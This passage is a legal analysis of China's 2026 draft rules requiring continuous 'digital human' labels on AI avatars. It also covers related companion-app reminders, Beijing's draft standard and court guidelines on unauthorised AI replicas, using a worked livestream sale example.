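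Such a clause sets out who does the work and who pays for a mistake, but it probably can't release either side from Article 13. If an avatar company promised to add the notice and forgot, a regulator could still act against the brand, which would then have to recover its losses from the avatar company.

The lawyers disagree about who counts as a provider and who counts as a user. 黄 usually classes a brand that rents a digital human as a user, while Ma counts businesses that deploy virtual customer-service agents as providers. Providers and users must both show the label, so the disagreement matters more for the other duties. A brand that counts as a provider may also have to run a complaint channel and file its algorithm.

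### Monitoring, review and logs

Article 15 would require systems to spot risks, respond to emergencies and remind people not to overuse the service. Companies would have to combine automated tools with human review, employ enough staff for the scale of their business, and keep logs. Digital Watch lists users alongside providers as having to set up the monitoring and emergency systems, so a brand using an avatar could not leave these systems entirely to the company that provides it.

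These duties concern risk in general, and neither 黄 nor Ma describes a duty to check the label. Still, a monitoring system that didn't flag a missing label would be hard to defend, because a missing label would break Article 13. A company could, for example, ask an employee to watch the stream, or use software that looks for the characters 数字人 ("digital human") in the picture every few seconds and alerts an employee when it can't find them.

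Having people watch a digital host that is on air around the clock would use up much of the saving that makes such hosts attractive, because 168 hours a week would take more than four people working 40 hours each. But the duty to combine software with human review doesn't seem to require constant watching, and a small seller could reasonably argue that alerts and spot checks are enough.

According to 黄, Articles 15, 17 and 23 say the parties must keep logs as the law requires and help regulators during inspections. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network logs to be kept for at least six months. The most useful log for proving compliance would record when the notice appeared and disappeared, its wording and who changed it. This log would not need any information about viewers, so keeping it for years would raise few privacy problems.

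### Complaints and action against violators

Providers would have to give users and the public a convenient way to complain, deal with complaints promptly and report back. When a provider discovers illegal activity on its service, the responses Ma lists include checking identity again, issuing a warning, limiting the account's features and ending the service. If the risk is significant, the provider would have to immediately suspend or end the service, deregister the digital human and deal with the effects.

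An honest brand that omits the notice would presumably get a warning and be told to add it. Deregistration makes more sense for a figure that impersonates a doctor or a celebrity, because adding the words "digital human" would not fix the problem.

Distribution platforms have a gatekeeping role, which the law professor 陈 describes as continually reviewing content and promptly blocking whatever breaks the rules. If a label is missing, a platform could take the milder step of adding the notice itself, which Article 13 seems to require.

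### Who must file an algorithm or assess risks

Article 21 requires providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to file their algorithms, report changes and cancel the filing when they stop providing the service. Technical supporters that meet the same test follow the same procedure, but 黄 does not list service users. A brand that only rents a host for use on Douyin would therefore not have to file.

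黄 says a retailer on a third-party platform can rely partly on the platform's own licences and account controls. A retailer that puts a digital human in its own app has more to check, including website registration, algorithm filing and the government's cybersecurity grading scheme. If it also lets the public create digital humans there, it may need a telecommunications licence.

Article 21 would change little for most AI avatar companies. 解, 任 and 周 point out that the Deep Synthesis Provisions already require providers and technical supporters that meet the same test to file their algorithms. Article 21 is harder to apply to a studio whose artists model a figure by hand and whose performers move it, because the studio may have no relevant algorithm to file.

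Filing also does not amount to approval of the label. The draft adopts the filing procedure in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, under which a company files within ten working days of starting its service, so a digital host could be on air before the CAC received the filing.

According to 王, the draft also links digital human services to the existing security assessment system. Companies have to guess whether they meet the public-opinion test, whereas the Companion Measures set user thresholds. 段 and colleagues report that a companion service must undergo an assessment when it launches or adds human-like interaction, when its technology changes significantly, or when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The company sends the assessment report to the provincial CAC office. A virtual girlfriend with a face could come under both sets of rules, but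 a virtual shop assistant that only answers questions about products is outside the Companion Measures.

Large operators may also face an ethics review. Ten government departments issued rules on the ethics of AI research and services on 2 April 2026, the day before the draft. 段 and colleagues think developing AI opinion leaders, or virtual hosts on a large scale, could trigger a review by outside experts. A company can skip this review if it has completed a filing or approval procedure whose conditions include ethics.

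### What a violation would cost

A company that broke the rules would first face a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem by a deadline. Under Article 24, as Ma summarises it, regulators could suspend the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the company refused to comply or the case was serious. The fine would rise to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if a violation endangered life or health and caused harm.

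Leaving the notice off a digital host selling lipstick would therefore almost never lead to the higher fine. That fine might apply if a synthetic doctor persuaded viewers to replace their blood-pressure medicine with a supplement and someone fell ill.

The ordinary maximum fine, roughly $15,000, would hurt an individual streamer but be trivial for Douyin. A suspension would be a greater threat to a large platform, especially during a holiday sale. Dishonest sellers already risk larger fines under the Advertising Law, which sets penalties for false advertising at 200,000 to 1 million yuan when regulators can't calculate the cost of the advertisement. Article 24 is probably most useful against careless businesses, which have little reason to resist once a regulator tells them to add the three-character label.

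A sales broadcast without a notice could break both Article 13 and the livestream rule of February 2026. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, the seller could be fined only once for that violation, according to whichever rule sets the higher fine.

### A three-hour sale and a 30-second clip

Suppose the draft becomes law unchanged, and a cosmetics brand rents a photorealistic, AI-generated host from an avatar company for a sale on Douyin from 8 pm to 11 pm. Another company supplies the speech engine. At 9:10 pm, an employee of the brand puts up a coupon banner that covers the label for ten minutes. The next day, a viewer posts a 30-second clip of the sale on Xiaohongshu.

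| Moment | Who must act | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | The avatar company builds an AI label into its output | Labelling Measures, Article 4 |
| 8 pm: the host appears | The avatar company, the brand and Douyin show the "digital human" notice | Draft Measures, Article 13 |
| 8 pm to 11 pm | The brand continuously alerts shoppers that technology generated the host | Livestream measures, Article 37 |
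| 8 pm to 11 pm | The brand declares the AI content to Douyin | Labelling Measures, Article 10 |
| 9:10 pm: the banner covers the label | The brand, the avatar company and Douyin restore the notice | Draft Measures, Article 13 |
| After 11 pm | Douyin keeps the replay for at least three years | Livestream measures |
| After 11 pm, if the public can watch the replay | The notice stays on the replay | Draft Measures, Article 13 |
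| Next day: the clip appears | The viewer declares the AI content | Labelling Measures, Article 10 |
| Next day: the clip appears | Xiaohongshu checks the metadata and adds an AI notice if the check or the declaration calls for one | Labelling Measures, Article 6 |
| Next day: the clip appears | Xiaohongshu shows the "digital human" notice | Draft Measures, Article 13 |

The table leaves out the speech-engine company because it is a technical supporter. A single notice reading "AI生成数字人" ("AI-generated digital human") could satisfy both sets of rules if it met the minimum size for AI labels.

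The banner shows why several parties should share the duty. The avatar company sends a correctly labelled picture to Douyin and may never see what the brand puts on top of it. Douyin can see the banner but might not recognise a very lifelike host as artificial. Only the brand is certain to know both that the host is artificial and that the banner is there.

Article 13 has no exception for gaps, even one of ten minutes, which is less than 6% of the sale. In practice, a regulator would probably accept a quick correction. Covering the AI label could also break Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, even if the employee did it by accident.

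If Douyin's player overlays the notice on the video and the company saves only the video, an investigator who opens the replay a year later will not see the notice, even though every shopper did. Douyin would need to save a record of the notice with the video.

The duty to show the "digital human" notice is less clear for the viewer who posts the clip. By copying and posting part of a sale, the viewer has reproduced and published information, as a service user does, but may not have "used" the service in the intended sense. 黄 lists consumers and fans separately from service users, which suggests that merely watching doesn't make someone a service user. The viewer's clearest duty is therefore the older one, to declare AI content. If a brand employee posted the same clip for the brand, Article 13 would apply much more clearly.

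Xiaohongshu has a harder task. If the clip arrives with its metadata, the platform can tell that AI generated the video, but none of the metadata label's seven parts indicates whether the video contains a digital human. To find out, the platform would have to recognise the figure, ask the viewer or read any notice still in the picture.

Article 13, as 黄 describes it, has no procedure like the one for AI labels, which bases a platform's notice on what the platform finds. Read strictly, the article would put Xiaohongshu in breach whenever it failed to label a digital human, even one that no person or program could have recognised. It would be fairer to hold platforms responsible only for digital humans they knew about or could have found with reasonable effort.

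A separate government plan could help platforms recognise digital humans. In January, Huanqiu (2026) reported in *工信部拟制定标准规范数字人身份标识* that the industry ministry was seeking comments on a proposed mandatory standard for identifying them. Every digital human in commercial or public use in China would have its own code, which would help regulators trace whoever was responsible. If the code were stored in a video's metadata, Xiaohongshu could use it to recognise the cosmetics host, but not in a screen recording, which would not retain the metadata.

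### Putting the label in the picture or over it

Article 13 requires a prominent and continuous notice in the display area but does not specify how to add it. The avatar company can build the notice into every frame of the video, or the app can display it on top as the video plays.

| Event | Words burned into the picture | Words overlaid by the app |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on the same app | They remain | They remain only if the app shows the overlay again |
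| Download | They remain | They disappear unless the app adds them to the file |
| Screen recording | They remain | They remain if they were visible during recording |
| Cropping | They disappear if they are outside the crop | They disappear if they were in the copy and are outside the crop |
| Mistake in the wording | Someone must correct the stream or recording | The app can correct it for every viewer |
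| A human presenter takes over | Someone must turn the words off at the source | The app needs to know about the change |

Burning a continuous notice into the picture is better for the 30-second clip, because every extract then includes the words unless someone removes them. If the only label were the two-second minimum at the start of an ordinary video, a randomly chosen 30-second extract from a three-hour recording would have about a 1 in 5,400 chance of including any of the label.

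Cropping is the main weakness. When someone turns a horizontal broadcast into a vertical phone video of the same height, only about 32% of the width remains. A central crop would keep a host standing in the middle but lose a notice in either corner. Words just below the host's face would survive and be harder to remove without spoiling the picture, but they would also get in the way of the necklace or lipstick the host is selling.

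An overlay suits a platform better, because the platform can add or correct the notice on thousands of streams with one software change. It is also the obvious remedy when a user uploads a video without a label. An overlay alone is risky for AI content, because the Labelling Measures require a provider that offers downloads to put an explicit label in the file itself.

The cosmetics brand would do best to choose an avatar company that burns the label into the video, and to ask Douyin to add an overlay if its software can no longer detect that label. Two permanent notices would be safer for compliance but would clutter the screen.

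### Objections about cost and proportion

In its summary on Mondaq, the law firm expects the rules on consent, labelling, filing and review to raise advertisers' compliance costs. Labelling is surely the cheapest of these, because avatar software already draws the whole picture and can add a few characters of text at almost no extra cost. Checking the host's speech, answering complaints and keeping someone available for emergencies cost far more.

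Ma objects that large platforms already have technical and human review systems, while the same standards could hold back small and medium-sized ones. Ma prefers something closer to the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which a platform's duties depend partly on its number of users and its influence. China could have many small firms in this field. Huanqiu puts the number of companies connected with digital humans at more than 1.14 million, though that total probably includes many that do little with them.

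Article 15 of the draft partly addresses this objection by tying staff and technical capacity to the scale of the business. But a company with three employees still can't tell whether one part-time reviewer is enough. A numerical threshold, like those in the Companion Measures, would help such a company more.

An operator's size is also a poor measure of the risk it poses. Cheap software lets a single seller produce fake doctors in minutes, so exempting small operators would exempt some of the people the CAC most wants to stop. 陈's proposal handles this better by grading services by risk, based on their purpose, how deeply they interact with people and how many people they reach. A one-person shop selling pills through a synthetic doctor could then face stricter checks than a national broadcaster using a cartoon mascot.

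Ranking by purpose is hard to apply when one host changes purpose during a broadcast. The cosmetics brand might sell lipstick until 10 pm and then a supplement that supposedly cures insomnia. Either the whole broadcast would need the stricter treatment, or somebody would have to notice the switch. Using the same label for every product would be simpler, and 陈's ranking could apply to licences, audits and human review instead.

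Ma also complains that the draft gives supporters, providers and users broadly similar duties despite their different roles. This criticism is stronger for providers and users, since Article 13 leaves supporters out of the labelling duty. Du Cuilan of the national internet emergency response centre told 王 that, besides labelling, users would share providers' duties to review content and respond to emergencies. Someone who rents an avatar for one evening would then need review and emergency arrangements that the avatar company already has.

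The officials answer that narrower duties leave gaps. Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology warned that so many parties are involved in a digital human that nobody can end up responsible. Du argues that duties at every stage, from creating the figure to spreading its videos, would make each party accountable. The coupon banner supports their argument, since a rule that bound only the avatar company would not have covered it.

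It supports a duty on the brand to keep the label visible, but not necessarily to build a second monitoring system. The CAC could let users rely on the provider's system for most risks and make them responsible for what they control, such as the script, the products and anything they put over the picture. 陈 says the draft already follows the principle that whoever actually controls the digital human is ultimately responsible. This is a sensible way to divide blame between a provider and a user, but it is less helpful for deciding who should act first while a sale is running, when waiting for the responsible party could leave shoppers without a notice.

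Ma also worries about how the duty to act quickly fits with the Civil Code. Under the Code, an online platform that receives an infringement complaint forwards it to the person accused and takes necessary measures, but it does not have to act on a user's report alone. The draft requires companies to suspend services immediately when there is a significant risk, which could push them to act before they hear from the accused. A rival of the cosmetics brand might falsely claim at 8:15 pm that the host copied an actress's face, and the sale could be over before the brand produced her written consent. Ma wants the CAC to explain how the two sets of duties work together.

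Compliance would cost less if tools automated more of it. 陈 suggests turning legal requirements into technical defaults, and the "digital human" notice is easy to build in. An avatar program could show it from the first frame and prevent users from switching it off. An individual streamer would then comply with Article 13 without hiring anyone, unless she covered the notice or used a program that didn't include it.

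## AI companion reminders, court guidelines and the draft's status, April to December 2026

On 10 April 2026, one week after the draft was published, the CAC and four other government bodies issued the Companion Measures as Order No. 21, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). The measures are binding and require a different kind of notice. They govern apps in which people talk to an AI friend, partner or confidant. Because they were issued as an order, they are a departmental rule and therefore outrank the Labelling Measures. They took effect on 15 July.

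### What the companion rules require

The Measures apply to services that use AI to imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer sustained emotional interaction to the public in China. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples, whether in text, pictures, sound or video. The Measures do not cover customer service, study aids or work assistants unless they involve sustained emotional interaction.

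The definition doesn't specify how long or how often people must talk before the interaction counts as sustained. An app sold as a virtual boyfriend clearly qualifies. A general chatbot is harder to classify, because one person may use it to fix spreadsheets and another to talk about a divorce every night. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, said of an earlier draft that numerical thresholds are hard to set in this kind of document. It expected national standards to supply the details.

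Article 18 requires providers to label AI content under the existing rules and take effective measures to tell users that they are dealing with an AI service, not a real person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must also use a pop-up, or something equally prominent, to remind the user that AI is generating the conversation. Under the same condition, Latham & Watkins also list a reminder of the time spent after every two hours of continuous use, though this reminder could equally apply to all users.

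It is unclear what counts as a sign of dependence. A company could look at hours of use, or search conversations for remarks such as "you're the only one I talk to", which would mean analysing very private messages. It also has a financial reason to classify few users as dependent, since those users are probably among its best customers. Regulators can check a two-hour timer much more easily than a company's judgement about a user's state of mind.

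Someone who has talked to an AI partner every night for a year almost certainly knows that it is AI, so the pop-up reminder gives them no new information. Clark and Lewandowsky's fake confession often still influenced people despite warnings, and affection may be at least as hard to undo. The pop-up may still help by interrupting a long session. The Measures also prohibit providers from encouraging emotional dependence and from obstructing users who want to leave a conversation.

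### How the reminder differs from the "digital human" label

| | Companion reminder | "Digital human" label |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | In force since 15 July 2026 | Proposal |
| What triggers it | Sustained emotional interaction with AI | A figure with human appearance |
| Who must provide it | Service provider | Service provider, service user and distribution platform |
| Message | The user is dealing with AI, not a person | Must contain 数字人 ("digital human") |
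| Timing | A general notice, plus pop-ups when a user shows signs of dependence | Continuous for the whole display |

段 and colleagues describe the Companion Measures as the first Chinese rules aimed mainly at how human-like AI can draw people in emotionally. They place digital humans between chat services and humanoid robots. The industry ministry has published a separate system of standards for humanoid robots.

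The timing suits each problem fairly well. New viewers keep joining a sales broadcast, but a companion app has the same user every day, who will soon stop noticing a line of text in the corner. A pop-up is harder to ignore, at least for the first few dozen times.

The messages also differ. The companion notice makes clear whether software or a performer is talking, which the "digital human" label does not, but it doesn't mention the figure.

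### Which notices an app would need

If the draft became law, both sets of rules would apply to an app offering an AI girlfriend with a generated face that moves as it speaks. A permanent line reading "AI生成数字人，非真人" ("AI-generated digital human, not a real person") could probably serve as the AI label, the "digital human" label and the general notice that the user is talking to AI. The pop-up would have to be separate, because a permanent line can't respond to a change in the user's behaviour. It also shouldn't cover that line.

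If the user locks the phone and continues by voice, the face disappears and Article 13 no longer has a display area to apply to. The Companion Measures would still apply because the emotional interaction continues. The provider would presumably need to speak its reminders, since the user would not see a pop-up on a dark screen.

The draft would change nothing for a text-only companion app, which needs the companion notices but would not need the "digital human" label. GB 45438-2025 already gives the app's users some protection by requiring a continuous AI label on chat screens, but it doesn't require anyone to watch for dependence.

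A bank's customer service avatar that only explains fees has a human appearance, so Article 13 would apply. But it doesn't offer sustained emotional interaction, so the Measures generally exclude it. Some press coverage omits this exclusion. For example, 郭 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, names customer service first among the uses of human-like interaction.

The exclusion depends on what the avatar does. If the bank gave it a memory and it began asking a widowed customer every week how he was coping, calling it "customer service" in the menu might not keep the bank outside the Measures. The bank would need the companion notices and a safety assessment before adding such a feature.

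Neither set of rules deals well with a performer who controls a digital figure and chats with lonely fans for money. The Companion Measures cover only services that use AI, so they probably don't apply. Article 13 would require only the "digital human" label, not a pop-up reminder, even though a fan could become just as dependent on this figure as on an AI companion.

### Beijing's draft standard and artist card

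The city of Beijing has been working on its own rules for identifying digital humans. A draft local standard from May 2026, *信息安全 虚拟数字人安全技术要求*, sets security requirements for making and using them. Beijing's police proposed the standard, and the city's market regulator would issue it. Local standards in China are normally voluntary, but regulators and customers can still expect companies to follow them.

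Clause 5.2.1 requires digital humans' output to have clear, obvious labels. Its examples are an "AI-generated" mark at the start and end of a text, a moving watermark at the opening of a video, and the characters 数字人 ("digital human") for a virtual presenter. Article 13 would make the same characters compulsory, but the clause doesn't require them to stay on screen, so a presenter's operator could arguably show them only at the start.

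The Beijing draft requires the visible label's position, size and colour to make it clearly visible without interfering with normal viewing, but sets no minimum size or fixed position. The label could therefore be adapted to a phone or a stadium screen, though an inspector would have no set measurement to check it against. GB 45438-2025 is easier to enforce because an inspector can measure whether the text meets its 5% minimum height.

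The draft has stricter requirements for hidden labels, which a company could place in the three-dimensional model or in the finished video. Software would have to be able to extract them even after compression, cropping and added noise. Ordinary metadata wouldn't reliably meet this requirement, so companies would probably need the kind of watermark that the national rules encourage but don't require.

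But the draft contains no test for this either. It doesn't specify how strongly to compress the video, how much of the picture to crop or how often the software must succeed. The same watermark might pass at a laboratory that trims a thin strip from the edge and fail at one that crops a horizontal broadcast to phone format.

The standard might also not cover some figures. It defines a digital human as a virtual character presented after "model training" of its appearance, voice, movements or similar features. A virtual singer modelled by hand and controlled by a live performer may involve no such training, although the CAC's definition would include her.

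The virtual idol Yuri has a "Digital Artist Card", which the Beijing Municipal Government describes as a compliance certificate. Before certification, a panel reviews matters such as intellectual property and the safety of the AI model's output. The card identifies a performer to regulators more than to an audience, because the city's account doesn't mention an on-screen label and viewers would learn nothing from the card unless the organisers displayed it. Article 13 concerns internet services, so it may not require a label at a live venue, but it would apply if the organisers streamed the show.

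### Replicas made without consent

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published 24-article guidelines on AI disputes, titled *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidelines are judicial policy, not new law or a formal judicial interpretation. They guide courts nationwide in applying existing laws such as the Civil Code, so they carry considerable weight in practice.

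Under Article 4, using AI to turn someone's name or likeness into a recognisable virtual figure, and using or publishing it without consent, infringes that person's rights unless a law provides otherwise. The same applies to training AI on someone's voice to produce a recognisable imitation. Courts must treat it as a separate wrong if whoever controls the figure or voice makes it behave improperly or spread falsehoods, and this lowers the reputation of the person copied or of someone else. A dead person's close relatives can sue over an unauthorised replica that harms that person's name, likeness or reputation.

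Chinese courts had reached similar conclusions before. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) describes an April 2024 case in which the Beijing Internet Court ruled that using AI to recreate a person's identifiable voice without consent can infringe their rights.

Article 4 makes no exception for labelled replicas. Its test is whether people can recognise the person, and a "digital human" label doesn't stop them from recognising a film star. A more informative label could even weaken the defendant's case, because "Digital double of" followed by the star's name would prove whom the figure was meant to represent.

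A label might have some effect on whether a court finds a company at fault. Under Article 3 of the guidelines, courts must normally find fault before imposing liability, and they consider factors such as transparency and the steps a company took to prevent harm. A label is some evidence of both. It would do little to help a seller who deliberately copied a star's face, knowing there was no consent. It might slightly help an avatar company whose customer misused its software, though checking that the customer had permission would be much better evidence of care.

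The label could matter more in a dispute about reputation. If a replica of an actress insults her fans, a clear notice that she isn't the one speaking may limit the damage to her reputation, but she would still have a claim over the use of her face.

Shoppers may also have claims. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026) reports that 周加海, head of the court's research office, said courts would support punitive damages where sellers use AI to pose as celebrities and their conduct amounts to fraud. Under the Consumer Protection Law, punitive damages for fraud are normally three times the price, so someone who paid 200 yuan for a face cream could claim 600 yuan. A "digital human" notice wouldn't necessarily defeat the claim, because shoppers could know that the figure was artificial and still believe that the star had licensed it and endorsed the cream.

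In copyright cases, the guidelines explicitly prevent anyone from avoiding responsibility merely because AI generated the disputed content. This rule concerns how the content was made rather than how it was labelled, but it suggests that writing "AI-generated" on an advertisement would do little to protect a merchant.

If a studio has an actor's permission to use a digital double but forgets to label it, the studio may break the labelling rules without infringing the actor's rights. Regulators would deal with the missing label, and the actor would have no grounds to sue unless the contract required a label.

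Article 4 concerns generative AI, so it doesn't directly cover a replica that artists model by hand. The person copied could still rely on the Civil Code, which protects a recognisable likeness in any medium. For such replicas, the draft's own ban on building digital humans from people's personal information without consent matters more than the guidelines, because it would apply whichever technique the artists used.

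Article 8 sets out when courts can issue injunctions before a full trial. 司艳丽, deputy head of the research office, gave 刘 the example of a woman whose face someone has put into a fake sexual video. If waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair, a court can order the uploader to stop and the platform or AI company to act promptly. Labelling the video would be unlikely to satisfy such an order.

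Under Article 7, generative AI companies can be liable for infringing output if they don't act promptly after the affected person notifies them. That person must supply preliminary evidence and their real identity, which partly addresses Ma's worry about false complaints. For example, a rival trying to get a cosmetics host suspended would have to pose as the actress whose face the host allegedly copied. But the guidelines govern liability in court, and don't determine how quickly a platform would have to suspend a service under the draft.

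### Where the draft stands

No final version of the Draft Measures seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the label remains as the CAC proposed it in April. Comments closed on 6 May, after which Digital Policy Alert listed the consultation as still being processed. On 5 August the law professor 陈 urged the authorities to put the draft into effect soon and to add detailed lists of duties and standards for penalties.

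The CAC moved much faster on AI companions. According to Digital Policy Alert, it published the draft Companion Measures on 27 December 2025, closed the consultation on 25 January and adopted the final rules on 10 April, 104 days after publishing the draft. The digital human draft has been pending for eight months.

The delay is too short to suggest that the CAC has abandoned the draft. The Deep Synthesis Provisions took almost ten months to go from draft to final text, and the CAC narrowed the labelling duty considerably in that time. Several provisions of the digital human draft might need similar work, including a definition that may cover cartoon streamers and film characters. The CAC has not explained the delay, so this is only a guess.

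Companies would probably have some time to prepare after a final text came out. The Companion Measures took effect 96 days after publication, the Labelling Measures 171 days after publication, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions 30 days after they appeared on the CAC's website. A month should be enough to add the three-character label to an avatar program, but it would be tight for a platform that had to find every unlabelled digital human in its users' videos.
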